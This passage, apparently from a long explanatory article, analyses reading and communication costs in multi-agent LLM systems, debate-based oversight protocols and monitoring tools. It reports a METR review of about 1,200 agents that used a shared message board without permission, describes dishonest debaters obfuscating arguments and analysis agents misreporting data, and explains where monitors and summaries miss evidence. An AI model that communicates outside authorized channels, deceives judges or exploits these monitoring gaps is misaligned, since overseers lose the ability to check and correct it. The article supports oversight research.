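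The saving therefore depends on how much the agents agree. The table compares S²-MAD with all-to-all debate for five agents and four rounds. The numbers in brackets are thousands of tokens per question.

| Model and benchmark | All-to-all | S²-MAD | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 93.3% (50.4) | 94.2% (2.8) | 94.5% |
| GPT-4, MMLU | 90.8% (61.7) | 88.1% (4.7) | 92.4% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 78.7% (70.9) | 77.3% (11.2) | 84.2% |
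| GPT-4, GPQA | 59.7% (109.6) | 60.8% (27.1) | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 40.5% (23.4) | 40.3% (11.4) | 51.3% |

Zeng and colleagues report a loss of less than 2%, but GPT-4 lost 2.7 points on MMLU. A vote among 40 independent GPT-4 answers scored 81.0% on MATH, higher than both debates, and used 27,900 tokens, far fewer than all-to-all exchange.

The filter also hides how many agents support an answer and all but one of the arguments for it. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, removing the filter raised accuracy from 85.6% to 87.6% and token use from 4,700 to 13,400. This is only one small test, but it suggests that repeated answers have some value. If all the agents make the same mistake, the filter ends the debate before any agent examines the reasoning.

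It also needs answers that a program can compare. A number or a letter is easy to extract, but two reports on the safety of a bridge may reach the same conclusion in different words. Zeng and colleagues tried measuring the similarity between whole texts. The best threshold was about 0.1 on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH, so users would have to tune it for each task.

### Turning the transcript into an image

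Halving the length of every message halves the number of message tokens agents read, but the total still grows with *n*². The growth rate changes only if all the messages together fit in a fixed number of tokens. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this by drawing the transcript as an image. Existing vision models turn the image into 256 tokens, and a small trained network converts them into a form the debating model can read. Each agent then reads the question and the 256 image tokens in place of the transcript, so the group's total grows with *nR* instead of *n*²*R*².

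With three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and five rounds on GSM8K, input fell from 59,200 to 4,500 tokens and running time fell from 131 to 58 seconds. Accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 77.6% for the text debate and 80.2% for a debate that used summaries. Wu and colleagues had to shorten the text debate's transcript in the last round because it exceeded the context limit, which put the text debate at a disadvantage.

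The image may hold less than these scores suggest. The total of 59,200 tokens implies messages of roughly 650 tokens, so the transcript before round 5 contains nearly 8,000 tokens, or about 31,000 characters. The reported number of image tokens allows only one image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels per call. If that image shows the whole transcript, each character gets about 33 pixels, a square less than six pixels wide.

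A test with smaller images suggests the same thing. Accuracy on MATH fell from 76.3% with full-size images to 71.2% with images of 224 by 224 pixels. At that size each character would get fewer than two pixels, too few to read, so the agents apparently needed little from the transcript. The scores are uncertain, since another table gives 46.8% for the same model and benchmark at full size.

Wu and colleagues argue that a group can tolerate this compression because different agents preserve different details, which they can combine. Their proof assumes that each agent loses details independently, but in their system all the agents read the same image, so a detail missing from it is missing for everyone. The experiments used only three agents, and the problem would grow with the group. For 100 agents, one image would have to hold 50,000 tokens of messages, about 195 for every image token.

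### Layers of agents

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes an orchestrator-worker design, in which a lead agent divides a question among several subagents that search in parallel in separate contexts and report their findings. Anthropic found that a single agent with tools used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. Separate contexts keep each agent's context small but do not keep total token use low. Anthropic also considered the design a poor fit for tasks where all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other.

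The orchestrator's reading still grows with the number of workers. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) states that an agent with a context window of *W* tokens can merge at most *W*/*m* reports of *m* tokens each. For GPT-6 Astra, that is 46 reports of 20,000 tokens. Beyond that, a larger budget can improve the reports but can't increase the number one agent can merge.

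A tree of merging agents avoids the limit. Each merger reads *b* reports and passes one summary up to the next layer. With *b* = 10, 1,000 workers need 111 mergers in three layers. The mergers read 555,000 tokens in total, 11% more than a single orchestrator would, and none reads more than 5,000.

Each layer can lose information, however. Liu and colleagues study this for yes–no questions on which every merger takes a majority vote. They describe accuracy by the amount by which the chance of being right exceeds the chance of being wrong, here called the lead. When the lead is small, one layer multiplies it by:

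α = γ[ρ + (1 − ρ)*f*]

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, and γ is 1 minus twice the chance that a merger misreads a vote. The factor *f* is the gain from a majority vote among independent agents, which is 1.5 for three votes, 1.875 for five and 2.46 for nine. A small lead grows from layer to layer if α is above 1. Otherwise, each added layer brings the result closer to a coin toss, however many agents vote at the bottom.

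The table applies the formula with a correlation of 0.4, the illustrative value used earlier for debates.

| Votes per merger | α without misreading | Misreading rate at which α falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.30 | 11.5% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 17.2% |
| 9 | 1.88 | 23.4% |

Mergers that read more votes tolerate more errors, so a tree should be as wide as the context allows. Even above the threshold, accuracy levels off, at about 90% for a deep tree with five votes per merger and 10% misread. That would be a large improvement for workers that are right 60% of the time, but would reduce accuracy if they were already right 95% of the time.

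Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions. Real merging agents can weigh arguments instead of counting votes, which could raise or lower these limits. Liu and colleagues also prove that with unlimited context, a central agent that reads everything can do at least as well as any tree, but the proof assumes that this agent uses what it reads perfectly. Since models use long inputs less reliably than short ones, a tree could be better well before the context window is full.

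### What agents lose when they hand over work

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much information is preserved when one agent summarizes its work for another. The tests used 56 small text games with hidden rules. Agents played a game several times, each time from a different starting situation, and could earn up to five points per attempt. A good description of the rules fits into 300 characters, and agents given one almost always succeeded.

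In one setup, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played once each, and each after the first received only a 300-character note from the one before. For most of the six models, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had on its fourth attempt. The notes failed to pass on between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience.

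Two more setups separated the causes. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over the last four attempts on the ten games where its loss was largest.

| What the next agent receives | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| The same agent continues, with its memory | 4.24 |

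Changing the agent did not lower the score. Writing one summary lowered it by 0.82 points, and repeatedly summarizing summaries lowered it by another 1.82. On the ten games where each model's loss was largest, writing every note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Asking for a different kind of note helped little, but raising the length limit from 300 to 1,500 characters helped a lot.

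The notes preserved conclusions fairly well. For the two strongest models, a rule that was right in one note was still right in the next note 87% to 89% of the time. But a missing rule appeared in the next note only about 15% of the time. An agent that saw an important clue without understanding it usually left it out of the note, so later agents could not combine it with their own observations. There was almost no loss in games that GPT-6.1 Sol could work out within two attempts.

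Liu recommends keeping the full record and writing each new summary from it. The next player's context stays small, but the summary writers have to do part of the reading that the notes were meant to avoid. Over eight attempts, they read 36 attempt records in total instead of 8, and that total grows with the square of the number of attempts.

The result also favours trees over long chains. In the tree with 1,000 workers, a finding passes through at most two summaries before the last merger reads it, whereas in a chain of 1,000 agents it could pass through hundreds. A tree can still lose a clue that matters only when combined with one from another branch, because the mergers that wrote the summaries never read both.

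### How much communication a task requires

The debate experiments suggest that agents can read much less with little or no loss. But every agent in a debate has the whole question and could answer it alone, so these experiments cannot show how much communication other tasks need.

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, study the opposite case, in which each agent has only part of the input. They prove bounds for an idealized language model in which every attention head looks at a single earlier position. For an input of *N* items divided equally among *w* agents, the bounds are:

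| Task | Messages required | Time with many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: find the value that belongs to one key | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking: apply a sequence of changes | Proportional to *w* | About *N*/*w* + log *w* |
| Lookup in *k* steps | Proportional to *k* | Proportional to *k* |

Recall needs almost no communication. Each agent checks its own part, and only the one that finds the key reports the value. This works equally well with 10 agents or 10,000.

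State tracking means working out the result of a series of changes, such as the position after a sequence of chess moves. The simplest example is parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Each agent can compute the parity of its own part of the string, and other agents can combine the results in pairs. Using more agents makes this faster, but every agent must report, because the answer can't be determined if even one report is missing.

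In a multi-step lookup, each answer determines the next question. To find the friend of someone's boss, a coordinating agent must first learn who the boss is and then ask about that person's friend, and different agents may hold the two facts. Adding agents does not make this faster, and the number of messages grows with the number of steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues count a message to all agents once, so with *w* agents the number of readings can be up to *w* times the message count.

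They also prove that if a task needs only a constant number of messages no matter how many agents share it, a single agent can solve it in a constant number of steps. Agents that divide a longer computation to finish sooner must therefore communicate more.

These bounds show that communication cannot always be cut without loss, but they do not support all-to-all exchange. State tracking needs about *w* messages, and in a tree each one needs only one reader. For 100 agents, that is about 100 readings, compared with 9,900 in an all-to-all exchange. The right messages still have to arrive, so having each agent read two random peers could fail at parity while an orchestrator with a similar amount of reading succeeds.

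The bounds apply to exact answers in the worst case, but approximate answers often suffice for real tasks. A random sample may be enough to estimate what share of 1,000 reviewers consider a design safe, though it could easily miss the one reviewer who found a crack.

### Which tasks tolerate sparse reading

Sparse reading is safest when the agents' messages are interchangeable. The table lists what different tasks need, based on the bounds and the debate and handover experiments.

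| Task | Who has the information | Reading that can suffice | What a poor cut would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question each agent can answer alone | Every agent | Two or three peers for a few rounds, or a plain vote | Some corrections |
| Finding one fact | One agent, which can recognize it | A report from that agent | The whole answer, if its report has no reader |
| An exact count, total or final state | Every agent has a part | One report from each, to an orchestrator or through a tree | Correctness, even if only one report is missing |
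| A lookup in several steps | Several agents, in an order not known in advance | One question and answer per step | The later steps, if the exchange stops too early |
| Working out a rule from scattered observations | Many agents, which may not recognize the important clues | Summaries written from the full record | Clues that no single agent understood |

The earlier tests with split facts show why the first row should not be a guide to the others. In HiddenBench, groups failed mostly because agents left out decisive facts. A filter that passes on only differing answers could make this worse, because if the shared facts lead all the agents to the same wrong choice, it finds no disagreement and stops the exchange before the private facts come up.

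The last row is the hardest case because no rule can select a clue whose importance nobody has recognized. Agents can instead search a shared record when they need something, so nobody has to decide in advance what each agent reads. In Chu and Shen's lookup test, for example, an agent made no errors when it could ask for the entry it needed. This helps only if the agent knows what to ask for. Otherwise, someone has to read the full record, or the group risks missing the clue.

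## What this means for oversight that uses or watches many agents

An overseer is a person or model that checks the work or conduct of agents. In oversight by a group, agents do the checking, for example by debating an answer or reviewing each other's code. In oversight of a group, an overseer reads what many agents did. The costs of reading and the weaknesses of long contexts suggest an argument that neither can scale:

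1. To check a piece of work, an overseer has to read it.
2. The text to read grows with the number of agents.
3. Overseers miss more in longer inputs.
4. As a group grows, an overseer therefore either leaves more text unread or reads it less reliably.

The argument also assumes that one overseer does all the reading.

### How a judge can decide without reading everything

In most of the debates described so far, agents exchange answers to the same question and then vote. The original proposal for oversight, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), instead uses a human judge. Two agents, each trying only to win, give competing answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

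One of the paper's examples is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, not a full list of points for and against each destination. If Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it, so when both debaters are strong, the line they choose is evidence about the arguments they left out.

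The same idea works for the earlier example of the bridge reviewers. Suppose 1,000 reviewers have each written a 500-token message, and the question is how many consider the design safe. Reading everything would take 500,000 tokens. In a debate, the judge could proceed like this:

1. Alice claims that 640 reviewers consider the design safe and gives a subtotal for each half of the list.
2. Bob disagrees and points to a half whose subtotal is wrong.
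3. Alice splits that half again and gives two new subtotals, and Bob again picks one.
4. After at most ten splits, one message remains, and the judge reads it.

The judge has checked ten additions and read a thousandth of the text. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her subtotals must be wrong too, so Bob can follow the error down to a single message. If her total is right, Bob cannot win. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers. It works only if the judge sees the actual message at the end, because agents could otherwise misreport what it contains.

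"AI safety via debate" includes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents debated by revealing six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when they revealed four. This suggests a judge can do well with a tiny part of the evidence if opponents select it, though recognizing a digit is much easier than judging a report.

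Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge in a debate needs to inspect. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with *s* elementary steps, the judge inspects at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, most of which identify the disputed step. That is 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

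The paper also says that a million-bit input needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That number is better understood as a minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input. Harder computations need more, but the number grows so slowly that the difference hardly matters.

### What the judge's small share depends on

Debate lets the judge check a claim without reading everything, but the debaters still have to read the rest. In the bridge example, Bob can tell which half is wrong only if he has counted the messages himself. Moving the long reading to the debaters is useful when the judge is a person and the debaters are fast models, but a debater that makes mistakes when reading 500,000 tokens may fail to find the error.

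Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The obfuscated arguments problem casts doubt on this hypothesis. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false. The honest opponent may know that the argument has a flaw but be unable to find it and show it to the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

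One solution is to require a complete argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which a debater must write out every step in a form that people could check if they had enough time. The opponent points to a step it considers wrong, and human raters judge only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For example, raters helping to train a model that drafts legal contracts would read a small, fixed number of sentences per contract.

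This guarantee requires that people can check the argument step by step, which rules out work that a model can do but cannot explain that way. The debaters must also be able to predict how people would judge each step. If people also judge every step consistently, a fixed number of judgements is enough.

If human judgements vary, the result also must not depend too strongly on small changes in them. The protocol measures this dependence with a number *K*. If the probability that raters approve each step changes by at most a small amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than *K* times that amount. The number of judgements needed grows with *K*².

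Some ordinary tasks have a very large *K*. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if raters approve every one. The contract is certain to pass if they are certain to approve each clause, but it passes only 37% of the time if the probability of approval is 99.9% per clause. A change of 0.001 in each clause's probability changes the contract's probability of passing by 0.63, so *K* is at least 630 and *K*² is at least about 400,000. Having people read all 1,000 clauses would take far less work.

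A fixed number of judgements can also be large. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, raters would have to judge the disputed step about 20 million times. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, so a practical version could need far fewer judgements, but the theorem guarantees only that the number does not grow with the length of the argument.

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, does without a complete written argument. It works as follows:

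1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a probability she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice has hidden it so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong. Bob needs compute comparable to Alice's. For example, if Alice claims that a large code change works, she has to supply reliable tests. Together, the tests can make the claim likely even if Bob doubts each one.

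However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by rating many subclaims slightly too low. The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not greatly change the conclusion's probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in a later version of their paper because an error in the original had invalidated the main theorem. An honest estimator can still defeat false arguments that are unstable, so the protocol errs on the side of rejection.

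This seriously restricts oversight of a large group. The claim that all 1,000 agents did their work correctly is like the contract with 1,000 clauses, because small doubts about each agent add up to a large doubt about the whole. Claims with redundant evidence, such as code supported by many overlapping tests, are more stable.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols that use one prover instead of two opponents, for computations that consult an outside source of answers, such as human judgement. All these results are mathematical. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as an open question whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

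### Dividing the reading among layers

The text an overseer has to read grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the reading within the group grows with the square of that number. In the running example of 100 agents and four rounds, agents with full-transcript visibility read 30.2 million tokens but write only 200,000. An overseer needs to read each message only once, and the total is a million tokens if it also reads 2,000 tokens of reasoning behind every message.

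The agents' combined output can still exceed what one reader can handle. Suppose 1,000 agents write 20,000 tokens each, for a total of 20 million. Twenty readers could each read a million tokens and write a 50,000-token report, and an overseer could then read the twenty reports, which total another million. The readers and the overseer would read 21 million tokens, only 5% more than the agents wrote.

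The table compares this with a single reader and with a deeper arrangement in which nobody reads more than 64,000 tokens, the effective length assumed in earlier examples. In the deeper arrangement, 334 readers each cover up to three agents, and 16 more merge their reports. All 350 write 3,000-token reports. The last column shows how long a person at the top would spend reading at 250 words per minute.

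| Arrangement | Total read | Top overseer reads | Tokens per agent at the top | Reading time at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer, no other readers | 20 million | 20 million | 20,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 20 readers in one layer | 21 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 350 readers in two layers | 21.05 million | 48,000 | 48 | 2.4 hours |

As with the earlier tree of merging agents, the total hardly changes. On GPT-6 Astra, reading would cost about $210 in the deeper arrangement and $420 in the single layer, because very long prompts cost twice as much per input token. The single layer would also need slight changes to fit the model's input limit of 922,000 tokens, such as using 22 readers with reports of about 41,000 tokens.

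The overseer gives up detail. In the deeper arrangement, about 36 words remain for each agent's work, which may be enough to say what the agent did and whether it succeeded, but not to show how a reader reached that conclusion. Readers are also likely to leave out a clue if they haven't understood its importance, as in the handover tests.

A connection between two agents' actions is especially easy to miss when their records go to different readers. Suppose one agent changes the unit in a shared file from metres to feet, and another later uses the file without noticing. Each record may look harmless on its own. If 1,000 agents are randomly divided among 20 readers, with 50 agents each, the chance that one reader sees both records is 49 in 999, or about 5%. With three agents per reader, it is about 0.2%. If different readers see the two records, the overseer can notice the problem only if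 both readers' reports mention the file. Assigning agents that used the same files to the same reader would help, as long as the groups are not too large.

An overseer can also reduce reading by escalating only difficult cases. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a system for healthcare, modelled on clinical hierarchies, that assigns each case to a tier of agents according to the case's complexity. It outperformed single agents and conventional oversight on five healthcare safety benchmarks. With feedback from doctors, performance in medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care) rose from 40% to 60%.

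The lower-tier agents were also crucial for safety in the tests. This makes sense in any system that escalates cases, because a mistake that the lower tier approves may never reach a higher one. If the lower tier recognizes 90% of dangerous cases, even a perfect overseer above it can catch at most 90%. Healthcare cases are mostly separate from each other, so the results provide little evidence about problems that an overseer can see only by comparing several agents.

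### Keeping summaries connected to their evidence

A summary loses less if the overseer can look up the material it summarizes. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The tool places events, token use, sub-agents' work and labels for the agent's activities on one timeline. A reviewer can trace each label back to the part of the transcript it describes.

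They demonstrate it on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to do a machine-learning research project and write a paper. The main agent started sub-agents 79 times, and these produced 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens. The report showed that the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing the manuscript, with little sign that they spent a sustained period developing hypotheses. A final score for the paper could have hidden this.

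Transect can also record which agents accessed the same files. That partly solves the problem of the shared file with the wrong unit, because a program can find the connection without a model having to recognize it in two separate reports.

The labels come from language models and can be wrong. Transect can run one model several times or compare different models, but as Pilditch and colleagues point out, agreement does not prove that a label is correct. The built-in labels for sub-agents reflect the instructions those sub-agents received, which may differ from what they did. Sub-agents produced 89% of the text, so a reviewer who relied on these labels alone could misjudge most of a run. One demonstration cannot show how many more problems reviewers find with the tool than without it.

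*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit of linked evidence more directly. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests whether a monitor, here a model that reviews an agent's work, can identify decisions that a user should verify. One part uses 100 real software-engineering sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor receives only the part of the session before the objection and must identify the decision and the evidence for it.

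They tested eight models with and without a method that organizes the record first. The method uses an ordinary program, not a language model, to group the user's requests, the agent's actions and its responses into behaviours and link each behaviour to its source. With the method, the average score on the sessions rose from 0.42 to 0.47 for identifying the decision and from 0.51 to 0.56 for finding the evidence. The evidence score improved for all eight models and the decision score for seven.

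These gains are consistent but small. Even with the organized record, the best model scored only 0.518 for identifying decisions. Links make it easier to check a finding, but they do not help much with a decision the monitor never noticed. Each session also involves only one agent, so the benchmark does not test whether monitors can find decisions that several agents made together.

### How reviewers perform on longer records

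The earlier long-context tests only partly support the claim that overseers miss more in longer inputs. Newer models find single items almost perfectly but still lose accuracy when each step depends on earlier ones. Monitors can also do badly on short records. Xu (2026, *The Oversight Gap*) found that nine models checking short exchanges averaged 60.9% on a test where guessing gives 50% and a simple program scored 100%. Telling the models what to check closed 61% of the gap.

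Longer inputs can also cause false alarms. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested monitors that check drafts before an agent acts on them, with the longest inputs eight times as long as the shortest. The table shows how often the monitors rejected drafts with nothing wrong.

| Relative length | Trained on lengths 1 and 2 only | Trained on all lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
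| 2 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 12.2% | 4.1% |
| 8 | 18.6% | 3.4% |

Monitors trained only on short examples did well at those lengths but increasingly badly on longer inputs. Training on all lengths removed most of the problem, so the decline came largely from unfamiliar lengths. Developers can reduce it if they know in advance how long the inputs will be. The test does not show whether the improvement would extend to inputs longer than those in training.

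False alarms matter more in a large group. If 1,000 agents each submitted one error-free draft of the longest length, the monitor trained on short examples would reject about 186 of them and the other monitor about 34. Someone would have to reread every rejected draft, which would use up much of the attention that the monitor was meant to save.

An overseer can often avoid long inputs by dividing the text into shorter pieces, as in the arrangement with 350 readers. The premise about length then no longer applies to each reader, but the overseer is more likely to miss connections between pieces. The best piece size depends on the model and on how far apart related events usually are, so finding it requires tests on records like those the overseer will read.

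### How METR reviewed the records of 1,200 agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a practical example. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had used a shared message board without permission during an incident in July 2026. In August, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research organization Redwood Research examined the records.

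| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Entries on the message board | About 1.2 million, mostly fragments of files |
| Distinct messages and files | More than 70,000 |
| Agent transcripts | About 1,300, often many millions of tokens each |
| Time at OpenAI | Six days |
| AI use for the analysis | About $400,000 in credits |
| Analysis written by AI agents | Well over 1,000 pages |

METR does not give the total number of tokens. If the transcripts averaged three million each, they would contain 3.9 billion tokens, 195 times as many as in the example of 1,000 agents. A person reading 250 words per minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost a century to read them all.

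The investigators therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, in several stages:

1. The model searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different type of behaviour. For every context window, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
2. Analysis agents, often with several levels of sub-agents below them, read the highest-rated entries and random samples of the others. They looked up the surrounding passages and wrote reports.
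3. The investigators read reports, many of the board's messages and selected parts of transcripts, and checked the agents' findings where they could.

This is layered reading with links to the evidence, and METR thinks a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI. It cost roughly $300 per transcript, which is moderate for the amount of text.

The models covered the text, but human review did not scale as well. The reports were long and hard to understand, and often did not highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, including those on large joint projects and team structures, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

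The analysis agents also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They often accepted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

Using one model for nearly all the reading also means that all readers may make the same mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found no lies in the model's analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed them. Having a different model read part of the text would make shared errors easier to detect, though two models can also have the same weaknesses.

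The investigators used random samples to check whether they had the right records. During their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts and tried to trace randomly chosen messages from the board to the agents that had written them. Too many had no match, and a larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided a much larger set. In a new sample of 100 messages, analysis agents found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

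Such a check takes about as much work for 70 million messages as for 70,000, since the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size. It can measure coverage or the error rate of AI readers with little work, provided that people can judge the sampled cases correctly. As with the bridge reviewers, though, it easily misses rare cases. A random sample of 100 agents will miss the only dangerous agent among 1,000 about 90% of the time.
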